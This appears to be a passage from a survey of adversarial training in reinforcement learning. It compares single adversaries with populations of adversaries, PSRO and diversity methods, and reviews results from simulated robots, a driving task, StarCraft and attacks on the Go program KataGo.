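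The strong claim, that no single adversary could match a population, is therefore false for the wind game unless "single adversary" means a single fixed behaviour. In that case, it is true almost by definition.

The robot could also learn to brace against a single adversary that does not mix. Bracing already scores higher than leaning under the original max–min formula, with a worst case of 7 rather than 0. Ordinary co-training misses this, but a learner trained as a Stackelberg leader would take into account that the adversary responds to either lean with the opposite wind.

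The weak reading, about single adversaries as researchers usually build and train them, survives these objections.

### What a population does not guarantee

A population can represent a mixture by having one member for each behaviour, and it may not need many members. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents a theorem for games with finitely many strategies. If the opponent has *n* pure strategies, a mixture of about log *n*/ε² strategies comes within ε of the best possible result. Squaring the number of opposing strategies doubles the size of the mixture, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

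According to the text, such theorems do not describe what happens when networks train. Suppose the robot in the wind game leans north. Every adversary then does more damage by switching to the south, so they all have a reason to become the same. Once the robot braces, both winds do equal damage, and the adversaries' reward gives them no reason to differ.

Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting parameters and noisy updates to make their adversaries differ. They expect the adversaries to diversify when the learner has several weaknesses, because a learner that adapts too closely to one adversary becomes vulnerable to another. That is plausible, but the training objective does not require the adversaries to differ.

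The fourth step can fail even with a perfect mixture. Suppose bracing earns 4 instead of 7. Against an even mix of winds, each lean averages 5, so the robot has no reason to brace. Always leaning north does as well against this mix as any other strategy, but it earns 0 in the worst case. The robust strategy is to choose a lean at random in each episode, which averages 5 against either wind. Training against the mixture gives a learner no incentive to randomize, and a deterministic learner is unable to.

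Training on the right mixture therefore guarantees robustness only if the robust strategy is the sole best response, as bracing was in the original game.

### Cycling

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the strategy that beats the opponent's last one goes from rock to paper to scissors and back. Each new strategy beats the one before, but the player never becomes harder to beat. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that this procedure cannot converge in any game without a pure equilibrium, because each player's current strategy is always pure.

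The wind game cycles too. The robot leans north, the wind turns south, the robot leans south, and the wind turns north. The robot never learns to brace, because against any one wind it gets more reward by leaning into it. Unlike the earlier toy game with reward θφ, the wind game has no pure equilibrium that better update steps could reach.

Training can also get stuck without cycling. Czempin and Gleave describe a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve through small changes but a very different opponent could still beat the learner. Training against one such opponent may only move the learner to another local equilibrium with a different weakness. They conjecture that if the opponents are varied enough, learning one generally sound policy may be easier than learning a separate answer to each.

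### Adding one best response at a time

The double oracle algorithm avoids cycling by keeping every strategy it finds. Each side starts with at least one strategy, and the algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, in which the players can use only the strategies found so far. This gives a mixed equilibrium.
2. For each player, search the whole game for a best response to the other player's mixture.
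3. Add these responses to the collection. If neither improves on the current mixture, stop.

In the wind game it finishes in four rounds:

| Round | Robot's strategies | Winds | Value of restricted game | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean north | North | 10 | South wind |
| 2 | Lean north | North, south | 0 | Lean south |
| 3 | Lean north, lean south | North, south | 5 | Brace |
| 4 | Lean north, lean south, brace | North, south | 7 | Nothing |

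The robot discovers bracing in the third round, when it first faces a mixture of winds. If east winds were allowed, the search for a best response to bracing would find them too. Duplicate adversaries do no harm here, because the algorithm chooses the weights. With three northerly adversaries and one southerly one, it can still give the south wind half the weight.

In a finite game, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium, but it may have to find every strategy first. It must do so in rock-paper-scissors, because the only equilibrium plays all three moves equally often. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even in very large games.

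An algorithm that repeatedly adds a best response to the current strategies can be extremely slow in some constructed games. In one, both players choose a number and the larger number wins, with a bonus for winning by exactly one. The best response is never more than one above the highest number found so far, so the search climbs at most one number at a time. If the players choose 20-digit binary numbers, there are about a million to climb through, even though the solution is for both players to pick the largest.

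Computing exact best responses is infeasible for a robot or a complex video game. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use reinforcement learning to approximate them, and call the method policy-space response oracles (PSRO). In each round, the algorithm trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the current mixture. It then plays the new policy against the other side's policies, records the average results in a table, and uses the table to choose the next mixture.

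Several older methods are special cases that choose the mixture differently. The cycling procedure puts all the weight on the latest policy, fictitious play spreads it equally over all past policies, and double oracle uses an equilibrium of the table.

Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may perform poorly in situations that the mixture never produces, so they give every policy in the collection at least a small probability.

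The guarantee is weaker with approximate responses, because a failed search for an improvement does not prove that the algorithm has reached an equilibrium.

PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn basic skills from scratch, and with 100 policies per side the table has 10,000 entries. Researchers were still working on both problems in 2026. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) addresses the experience needed to train responses, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) addresses the simulated games.

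### How many strategies a game requires

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an account of when populations are necessary. It describes a game as a spinning top. The height represents skill, where stronger strategies beat weaker ones, and the width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is widest in the middle because very bad and very good strategies leave little room for cycles.

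The middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses players that signal their identities through their early moves and then win or lose according to a prearranged table. Nobody would play this way, but a learning algorithm has to get past the same kind of cycle.

In a simplified model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If a population contains an entire layer, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher layer, so beating the whole population guarantees progress. The population needed depends on how many strategies are in the layer at the learner's level. Where no strategies beat each other in a cycle, one opponent is enough. A learner that starts with more skill, for example by imitating human experts, may start above the largest layers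 and need fewer opponents.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on simplified versions of real games, most with about 1,000 sampled strategies. They began with a population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but once the population passed a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the best strategies in almost every case. In the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles, no population size helped.

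This suggests that the benefit of adding adversaries may appear at a threshold rather than grow steadily. The theory does not determine the threshold for a robot, because it covers symmetric games, in which both players have the same options. Even for a board game, finding the exact width would require searching the whole game tree.

### When diversity lowers exploitability

PSRO adds strategies because they win, so they may not differ much from the existing ones. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) reports that ordinary versions of PSRO tended to rediscover strategies already in the population. Adding a reward for diversity brought exploitability close to zero in almost all of the 28 games tested.

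Such methods measure diversity by comparing strategies' results against the current opponents, and they favour new strategies with unusual results. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticise this measure, proving that a population can become more diverse by it without becoming any harder to exploit.

Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has improved moves. Each improved move beats the ordinary version of itself, instead of drawing with it, and otherwise gives the same results. The player already has the first three strategies below and must choose between the last two:

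| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Improved rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Improved paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate A: improved scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate B: half rock, half improved rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The opponent's current population plays only rock and paper. Against those moves, candidate A gets the same results as ordinary scissors, while candidate B gets a new pattern. B therefore scores higher on a measure of diversity based on results. But B is never better than improved rock, which the player already has. Adding B leaves the average guaranteed by the best mixture at 0.20, while adding A raises it to 0.33.

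The same problem can arise with adversaries. North and south winds reduce a bracing robot's reward by exactly the same amount, so they look like duplicates when compared by reward. Yet if either were removed from training, the robot would learn to lean against the other.

Yao and colleagues propose measuring behaviour instead. They define the policy hull as the set of all mixtures of a population's policies, and reward a new policy both for winning and for its distance from the hull. If one population's hull contains another's, its best mixture is no more exploitable than the other's. They also prove that if the best new policy their method finds no longer enlarges the hull, the population contains an equilibrium.

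This reply shows that adding variety of this kind does not make the best available mixture worse, but the variety may still be useless. Candidate B, for example, enlarges the policy hull because the player could not previously play ordinary rock, yet it improves nothing. So the reward for winning has to steer the search towards useful differences.

Yao and colleagues' experiments also point to a balance. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, they varied only the weight on diversity:

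| Weight on diversity | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.664 |

Compared with no diversity reward, giving the reward a moderate weight cut exploitability by about 40%, while the largest weight increased it. Each average comes from only three runs, but the basic method stayed the same when the diversity reward changed. Calculating the reward took about 8% of the computing time, compared with 60% for training the best responses and 31% for filling in the table of results.

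## Populations of adversaries in simulated robot control

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the case for populations on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), repeats three steps:

1. At the start of each episode, pick one adversary from the population, with equal probability for each.
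2. Run the learner and that adversary together until the episode ends. The adversary sees the same state as the learner and adds its own joint commands to the learner's.
3. Once the episodes add up to about 100,000 time steps, update the learner on all of them and each adversary only on the episodes it took part in.

Both sides learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that, like TRPO, keeps each update small. An adversary's commands can be at most a quarter as large as the learner's. The simulator limits the two sets of commands separately. If it limited their sum, the learner could cancel the adversary's commands by keeping its own at the maximum.

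Every learner trained for 700 rounds, or about 70 million steps, regardless of how many adversaries it faced. Each adversary learned from about 33,000 steps per round in a population of three, and from about 9,000 in a population of eleven, the largest in the study.

Random starts and noisy updates are the only source of variety among the adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues did not report how different the trained adversaries were, so their results are more direct evidence about the number of adversaries than about their variety.

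They compared populations of three and five adversaries with a single adversary, no adversary and domain randomization, using ten random seeds for each. They chose settings such as the learning rate using a validation set in which the robot's torso mass and the friction varied over a grid. The final test used eight other conditions. In each one, some parts of the robot or the floor had the highest friction in the range and all the others had the lowest. The domain randomization policies were trained on the validation ranges, so they had already encountered the kind of change being tested.

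### Swapping adversaries between runs

Vinitsky and colleagues first tested trained learners against adversaries from training runs with other random seeds. Learners trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against the others. Learners trained against three adversaries generally did well against every set of three.

The result for single adversaries is convincing. An adversary from another run is still within the permitted set, so the learners' low scores against it show that they were far from solving the minimax problem, despite their good training scores.

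The result for populations is harder to interpret. Each of the three adversaries had only a third of the training, so they may have been weaker, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge. Each score was also an average over three adversaries, so two harmless ones could mask a dangerous one. Adversaries were swapped only within each group, so the learners trained against three were never tested against the single adversaries that had done so much damage to the other group.

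The swap test used held-out adversaries, but no new adversary was trained against a frozen learner to find its particular faults, which can make a large difference. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared the strongest 5% of attack settings against each of several defences and found little overlap. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against another. The paper therefore tested each learner against up to 1,296 learned adversaries of a single type, where earlier work had used 30, 50 or 216.

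Vinitsky and colleagues used their other tests to rule out that the adversaries were just weak. If training against three adversaries also prepared a robot better for changes in friction, the robustness was probably real.

### Results under changed friction

These are the mean rewards over the eight test conditions:

| Robot | No adversary | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
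|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1636 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 3656 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3613 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

The best population beat the single adversary on all three robots, by 75% on Hopper, 13% on Half-Cheetah and 2% on Ant. On Ant, five adversaries did no better than one. Domain randomization scored highest on Hopper and Ant.

The single-adversary baseline gave inconsistent results. On Hopper, it nearly doubled the test reward compared with no adversary, but it scored slightly lower on the validation set (1094 versus 1182). Pinto and colleagues had found more consistent benefits from one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the hand-picked points on the body where Pinto's adversary could push.

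The Hopper average also hides a sharp split. In five of the eight tests, three adversaries beat domain randomization easily, and in the other three they fell far behind. Within each group the scores were almost the same from test to test, so the eight tests behave much like two. Averaging within the groups gives:

| Hopper tests | No adversary | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
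|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (five tests) | 420 | 1608 | 1166 | 2192 | 2148 |
| Second group (three tests) | 557 | 1683 | 497 | 603 | 590 |

The groups seem to differ in the friction of the robot's foot, which is low in the first and high in the second. This assumes that the labels of the last two tests are swapped in the results, as their order in the paper suggests. Adversarial training taught the robot to cope with a slippery foot but barely helped when the foot gripped too well. If there had been six tests of the first kind and two of the second, the population would have had the higher average.

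On Hopper, domain randomization clearly beat the population of adversaries in the worst case, which is what adversarial training is supposed to improve. Its lowest test score was 1560, compared with 600 for three adversaries. Adversaries that alter joint commands may be unable to imitate a change in friction, so this result doesn't mean the population failed at its own task. But an engineer worried about friction would have done better to randomize it.

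Ant shows a similar split, with rewards above 5,000 in four tests and below 1,400 in the other four. Training against a population did slightly better than training against one adversary in the easy tests. In the hard tests, the average reward was 850 with one adversary, 773 with three and 725 with five, but these scores varied so much that the order may be due to chance.

On Half-Cheetah, training against a population of adversaries raised the average reward but also made the reward more variable. Its standard deviation was between 260 and 730 with one adversary, depending on the test, and between 720 and 1,620 with three.

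### Why domain randomization failed on Half-Cheetah

Domain randomization did badly only on the Half-Cheetah robot, where it did worse than no robustness training. During training, friction varied from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value. The learner ran well on the most slippery surfaces but much worse on the rest. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, domain randomization became the most robust method.

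They attribute the failure partly to the objective, since a high average can hide poor results in some conditions.

That can't be the main reason here, though. On the validation set, which covered the same range of friction and mass as the training, domain randomization averaged 3864 and ordinary training averaged 5659. A learner that had maximized the average would have scored at least as well as ordinary training did. Training must have got stuck, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that optimization was partly to blame. Widening the range gradually, as OpenAI did for its robot hand, might have avoided the problem.

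Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that populations are easier to use because the designer doesn't have to choose such a range. This helps when nobody knows what will differ outside the simulator. But the designer still has to limit the adversaries' strength, and in this study they chose the learning settings for every method using tests with altered mass and friction.

### Why three adversaries did best on Hopper

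Vinitsky and colleagues studied the effect of population size by training Hopper with up to eleven adversaries, at which point their machines ran out of memory. Test reward rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined.

Their explanation is that, with a fixed training budget, a large population contains poorly trained adversaries, and the learner picks up habits that exploit their mistakes. This fits the results, but they did not test it by giving larger populations more training steps, and they say they have not shown it to be the cause. Another possibility, as in the wind game, is that several of the eleven adversaries learned the same attack, which gave that attack too much weight in training.

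The fixed budget makes the comparison with a single adversary fairer. Training with one adversary used the same 70 million steps as training with three, so extra simulation can't explain the gain on Hopper.

Vinitsky and colleagues leave open what does explain it. A population might approximate a mixed strategy, as the theory suggests, or it might just be more likely to include at least one strong adversary. If half of all random starts led to a strong adversary, a group of three would include at least one seven times out of eight.

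These explanations lead to different predictions. If only an adversary's strength matters, engineers could train several adversaries, keep the most damaging one and train the learner against it alone. If the mixture matters, that learner should fail against the discarded adversaries. The 2020 study did not include this experiment.

### Training on the worst few adversaries

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, favour an explanation based on search. They prove that the worst of *m* adversaries, if each is free to become anything in the permitted set, does exactly as much damage as the worst single adversary:

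$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m}\;\min_{i}\;h(\theta,\phi_i)=\min_{\phi}\,h(\theta,\phi)$$

A population therefore does not change the solution of the minimax problem, so any benefit must come from making that solution easier to find. The same is true of the average that RAP uses. For a fixed learner, each adversary lowers the average most by doing as much damage as it can, so in an exact solution all of them would be as damaging as the worst one.

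They also consider drawing adversaries at random. Suppose a share *p* of the permitted adversaries come close to the worst case for a given learner. The chance that *m* independent draws miss them all is

$$(1-p)^m$$

If each draw has a 5% chance (*p*) of being a near-worst adversary, ten draws include one about 40% of the time, and 59 draws are needed to raise that to 95%. For neural networks *p* is probably tiny, because hardly any random network is a competent adversary. Another theorem covers adversaries chosen to be distinct from one another. Dong and colleagues interpret it as showing that a modest number is enough, but its inequality gives a minimum size for such a set, not a maximum.

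In practice, Dong and colleagues train ten adversaries with an algorithm called ROLAH. In each round, ROLAH runs the learner against all ten, updates only the three that lower its performance most, ranks the adversaries again, and trains the learner on episodes with the worst three. EPOpt similarly trains on the worst share of cases, but ROLAH selects whole adversaries. Dong and colleagues argue that averaging over all ten gives too little weight to the worst case, while the single worst adversary may represent a situation that would never occur.

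They then did what the 2020 study had not, and trained fresh adversaries against each frozen learner, with ten seeds. Their comparison included RAP with ten adversaries, so it is also a partial replication. All of the adversaries pushed on chosen points of the body, as in RARL. The scores are normalized rewards under the worst attack:

| Robot and learning algorithm | One adversary (RARL) | Ten, drawn equally (RAP) | Worst three of ten (ROLAH) |
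|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2D, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Walker2D, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

RAP clearly outperformed a single adversary in only one of the six rows, did about as well in four, and did much worse on Hopper with PPO. More adversaries alone did not reliably make these learners harder to exploit. ROLAH did much better than a single adversary in five rows and matched it in the sixth, though several of its averages have standard deviations above 0.2.

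RAP may have been at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues list a batch size of 4,000 steps, far below the 100,000 in the original study. If ten adversaries shared 4,000 steps, each learned from about 400 per update, less than half of a full-length Hopper episode. Ten adversaries is also well above the population size that worked best in the 2020 study.

Some of ROLAH's improvement over the other methods may come from more simulation. Ranking ten adversaries twice per round takes extra episodes, and Dong and colleagues do not say that they gave the other methods the same total number of episodes.

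In one variation, they kept the population at ten but updated all ten adversaries in every round. The score on Hopper under the worst fresh attack fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the learner did badly even against the worst adversary in its own population. A possible reason is that old attacks disappear when every adversary changes at once. An adversary that isn't updated keeps its old attack, so if the learner forgets how to resist it, that adversary returns to the worst three and the learner has to train against it again.

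### Adversaries on the road

A driving experiment gives the strongest evidence that the number of adversaries can matter. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained a car to follow another on a simulated motorway. The adversary drove the lead car and tried to cause a collision. The researchers limited the lead car's speed to between 12 and 30 metres per second and capped its braking and acceleration so that every collision was avoidable.

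Kuutti and colleagues started with a learner network that imitated a competent driver and kept about two seconds behind the car in front. They then co-trained it with 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 adversaries, each in its own copy of the simulation. The adversaries received more reward as the gap closed. The learner was trained to reduce their reward, with a penalty for departing from its original driving.

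Training lasted 2,500 episodes in total for every population size. Kuutti and colleagues then froze each learner and trained five fresh adversaries against it, for another 2,500 episodes each. The collision counts below are averages over the five:

| Adversaries in training | Training episodes per adversary | Collisions in 2,500 test episodes | Test episodes before first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
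| None (original driver) | – | 800 | 245 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,150 | 16 |
| 5 | 500 | 456 | 538 |
| 10 | 250 | 224 | 532 |
| 25 | 100 | 78 | 1,146 |
| 50 | 50 | 320 | 775 |

A car trained against one adversary was easier to crash into than a car with no adversarial training. Training against 25 adversaries reduced collisions by 90% compared with the original driver, and a new adversary needed more than four times as many episodes to cause its first collision. All the learners in the table still drove without collisions in ordinary traffic.

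The best number of adversaries was 25 here and three for Hopper, but the curve has the same shape. Kuutti and colleagues also blame the fixed budget, since 50 episodes with each adversary may be too few to learn how to counter it. They expect larger populations to keep improving results if the budget grows too. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning competitive behaviour, describes this as a general difficulty, since a finite budget cuts each adversary's training short, leaving the population full of under-trained policies.

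There are two reasons for some caution about these results. The adversaries had already trained against the original driver before co-training began. This probably helped the large populations, because 100 episodes would be very little training for an adversary starting from scratch. The five repetitions also appear to be of the test adversary, not the learner, so a lucky training run for the learner could explain part of the difference between population sizes.

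A count of failures can mislead. One learner trained against a single adversary that never changed, with no penalty for departing from its original driving. The fresh adversaries caused no collisions with it, but in ordinary traffic it stayed an average of 21 seconds, or almost 600 metres, behind the car in front. When Kuutti and colleagues restored the penalty but kept the adversary fixed, the fresh adversaries caused 2,490 collisions in 2,500 episodes.

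### Adversaries within a team

In cooperative control, several learners share one reward, and an adversary can do damage by taking over one of them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues studied this with teams of StarCraft II units in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (2023). An attacker chooses a teammate and a moment, and forces that teammate to take the action it rates worst. The attacker can do this only a fixed number of times per episode, because the team would have no chance against unlimited attacks.

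The ROMANCE method rewards variety directly, unlike the method of Vinitsky and colleagues. It trains each attacker to reduce the team's reward, and adds a bonus when the attackers in a population choose different victims in the same situation. The team trains against attackers selected from an archive of strong and varied ones from earlier in training, so it keeps practising against old attacks while new ones evolve.

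Yuan and colleagues report that the resulting teams were at least as robust as those from other methods. ROMANCE combines variety, an archive and a population, so this result does not show how much each contributes.

The variety is also narrow, because the attackers all interfere in the same way and differ only in whom they attack and when. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place ROMANCE's attackers among those that hit one teammate at a time without coordinating successive attacks. A team can learn to compensate for such attacks, for instance by healing or guarding the victim. Their own attack hits one teammate first, then those whose behaviour changes most in response, usually the ones coming to help. They found that existing robust training methods were highly vulnerable to it.

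Coordinated attacks correspond to the east wind in the earlier example. Lee and colleagues closed this particular gap by training teams against their new attack.

In cooperative tasks, an adversary can always lower the team's score by refusing to help, but this teaches the learner very little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore requires every adversary to be a best response to some possible partner. Its diversity objective rewards each policy for doing well with a copy of itself and, with a weight of 0.25, for doing badly with the other members of the population. This means the policies have to be competent in incompatible ways, which rules out simply refusing to help.

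### Recent work

Research in 2026 has mostly not addressed the question the 2020 study raised. Even the broad benchmark from Chen and colleagues omits populations of adversaries.

Other researchers have continued to improve the single adversary, which raises the standard that a population has to beat. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that an unrestrained adversary wastes training by repeatedly knocking over a robot that is already falling. They penalize the adversary whenever the robot is in a risky state, such as when its torso is too low, so the adversary attacks hardest when the robot is stable. A walking robot trained this way earned higher and steadier rewards than one trained against an adversary that ignored risk. Strengthening the attacks in risky states made training much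 less stable.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several adversaries, though these were language models that write programs. Five attackers interfered with the software of a simulated self-driving car, and one defender had to write a single program that worked against all of them. After each of eight generations, both sides received their opponents' code and the results, then revised their own programs.

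The early generations show how varied attacks can lead to a general defence. The defender first tried to repair individual messages, and in the second generation all five attacks stopped the car from reaching its goal in time. False obstacles, false speed limits and false stop requests all had the same downstream effect, so the defender then took over the car's throttle, brakes and steering directly. In the third generation the car reached its goal in all five matches.

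The success was brief because the new program switched itself off if it detected another program sending commands to the same controls. In the fourth generation, one attacker sent such commands on purpose, and the car crashed. The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches over all eight generations. In a parallel study with a walking humanoid robot, the defence succeeded in only 11 of the 90 episodes in which the attack was strong enough to stop an undefended robot.

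Benaharon and colleagues ran each study once and did not include a defender that faced a single attacker. Each coding session had its own time limit, so five attackers had more total working time than one would have had. A fair comparison would give a single attacker the same total time and then test both defenders against new attacks.

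## Freshly trained opponents in games

Two-player games are well suited to the hardest test of robustness, which is to train a new adversary against the finished learner. In the robot studies, a designer had to decide where the adversary could push and how hard, but in a game the adversary is the other player and can make any legal move. It is also clear when the learner has failed, and researchers can measure how much training the new opponent needed to beat it.

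Game-playing programs usually learn by self-play, which means playing against current or earlier copies of themselves. This is already a kind of adversarial training, so one might expect the resulting policies to be hard to beat.

### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that other researchers had trained by self-play for simulated robot sports. In one game, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. The policies had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze these policies and trained new opponents against them for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

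The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the runner's original opponent. The new blocker never stood up; it lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The runner was reacting to what it saw. Gleave and colleagues gave a copy of the runner a fixed, typical value for the blocker's position, so it could not see its opponent. This blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games, although it lost 78% of games to the normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of games against the ordinary runner, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain its losses to the new blocker.

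Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the new blocker, whose win rate dropped to about 10%. The hardened runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against one blocker or the other at random, kept most of its skill. But when the researchers trained a fresh blocker against each hardened runner, the fresh blockers won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner.

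These newly trained blockers lay flat and tripped the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this change encouraging because the runner no longer fell merely from seeing its opponent. They proposed extending the defence to a growing pool of opponents.

The attack did poorly in one game, sumo wrestling between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe the opponent's joint positions, compared with 24 for humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suspect that a learner is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of the learner's observations.

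### Populations of up to 80 opponents

Czempin and Gleave tested a population defence in two much simpler games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score points by hitting each other with a beam. For each population size, Czempin and Gleave trained five learners for 25 million steps each, and then trained three fresh attackers against each frozen learner for up to 50 million steps. This is a harder test than the 2020 swap test, whose adversaries had trained against other learners. They mainly measured how many steps an attacker needed to outscore the learner.

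Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average against learners trained by self-play, and almost twice as many against learners trained with 80 opponents. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 opponents generally followed the same trend, with a lot of noise and smaller gains at the larger sizes.

With 80 opponents, this protection took about 2 billion training steps in total, 81 times as many as self-play, while the computation needed for the attack less than doubled. Czempin and Gleave defend the extra training by arguing that further self-play is usually useless once a policy has settled, whereas training against a population at least gives a defender a way to use spare computing power. They also point out that a defender can sometimes limit how often an attacker plays against the learner.

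The result also depends on how long the attackers train. With continued training, they eventually beat the population-trained learners on average. Against self-play learners, the attackers' average score fell after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the test. Czempin and Gleave attribute this drop to the attackers' unstable training. Self-play also produced learners of very uneven quality, some of which were robust by luck.

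The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defending player knows which one is the real target. The attack failed in this game until the researchers added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless symbols. Training against two opponents then made the learner much harder to exploit, and fresh attackers needed to train for at least as many steps as the learner had. Training against four, eight or 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit.

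Czempin and Gleave suggest another possible explanation besides the game's small number of strategies: a little variety may have been enough to teach the learner to ignore the channel. In both games, the opponents differed only in their random seeds, so the results don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of opponents. It remains unclear whether fewer opponents would work as well if they were trained to be as different as possible.

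### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, had already used opponents with different roles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its league. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to become the final players. They faced past players from the whole league, most often those that beat them. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents to find their faults. Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

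A main exploiter is much like a freshly trained adversary, except that the main agent can learn from its attacks. Both kinds of exploiter periodically returned to their starting parameters, which encouraged them to find new strategies instead of refining old ones. The league saved copies of its agents during training and had produced almost 900 players after 44 days.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of adding exploiters in a smaller experiment on one map with one race. A league of main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. With a total gap of 284 points, the stronger player is expected to win about 84% of games. A separate score for how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

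These gains came from opponents with different goals, although adding the exploiters also increased the number of agents in training. Past opponents helped too. An agent trained only against its current self was rated almost as highly as one that also met past players, but its win rate against the past opponent it did worst against was 46%, compared with about 70% for the other agent.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server. It played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the games did not directly measure how exploitable it would be if people could play it repeatedly. The main agents also improved against held-out agents that followed particular human strategies, but this is an easier test than facing a freshly trained adversary.

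*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a later paper, varies the exploiters more deliberately by giving each one a goal to pursue. It reports that these exploiters are much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses.

### A blind spot in Go

The robot players in the 2019 study were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, so testing them avoids this problem.

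In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points beside it are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A cyclic group forms a closed ring around enemy stones.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and meanwhile surrounds that ring from the outside. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late and loses the entire ring. An amateur who saw the threat would capture the small group in the middle.

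Before each move, KataGo looks ahead with a tree search, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Each visit extends the search by roughly one position, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and its training used about a tenth as much computation as KataGo's.

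In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness. They wanted a program that makes no mistakes a human could easily correct and that an attacker trained with little compute cannot reliably beat. Go looked promising for this because the attack is easy to describe and beginners quickly learn to avoid it.

### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developer had already begun a defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that the attacker had used, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against one of these networks, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The attacker's training took 8% as much computation as the network's, and the attacker's new strategy was only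 a slight variation on the old one.

The defence and the attacks continued for over a year. Each row below shows a KataGo network and the results of a cyclic attacker trained to beat it:

| KataGo network | Time spent training on attack positions | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | – |
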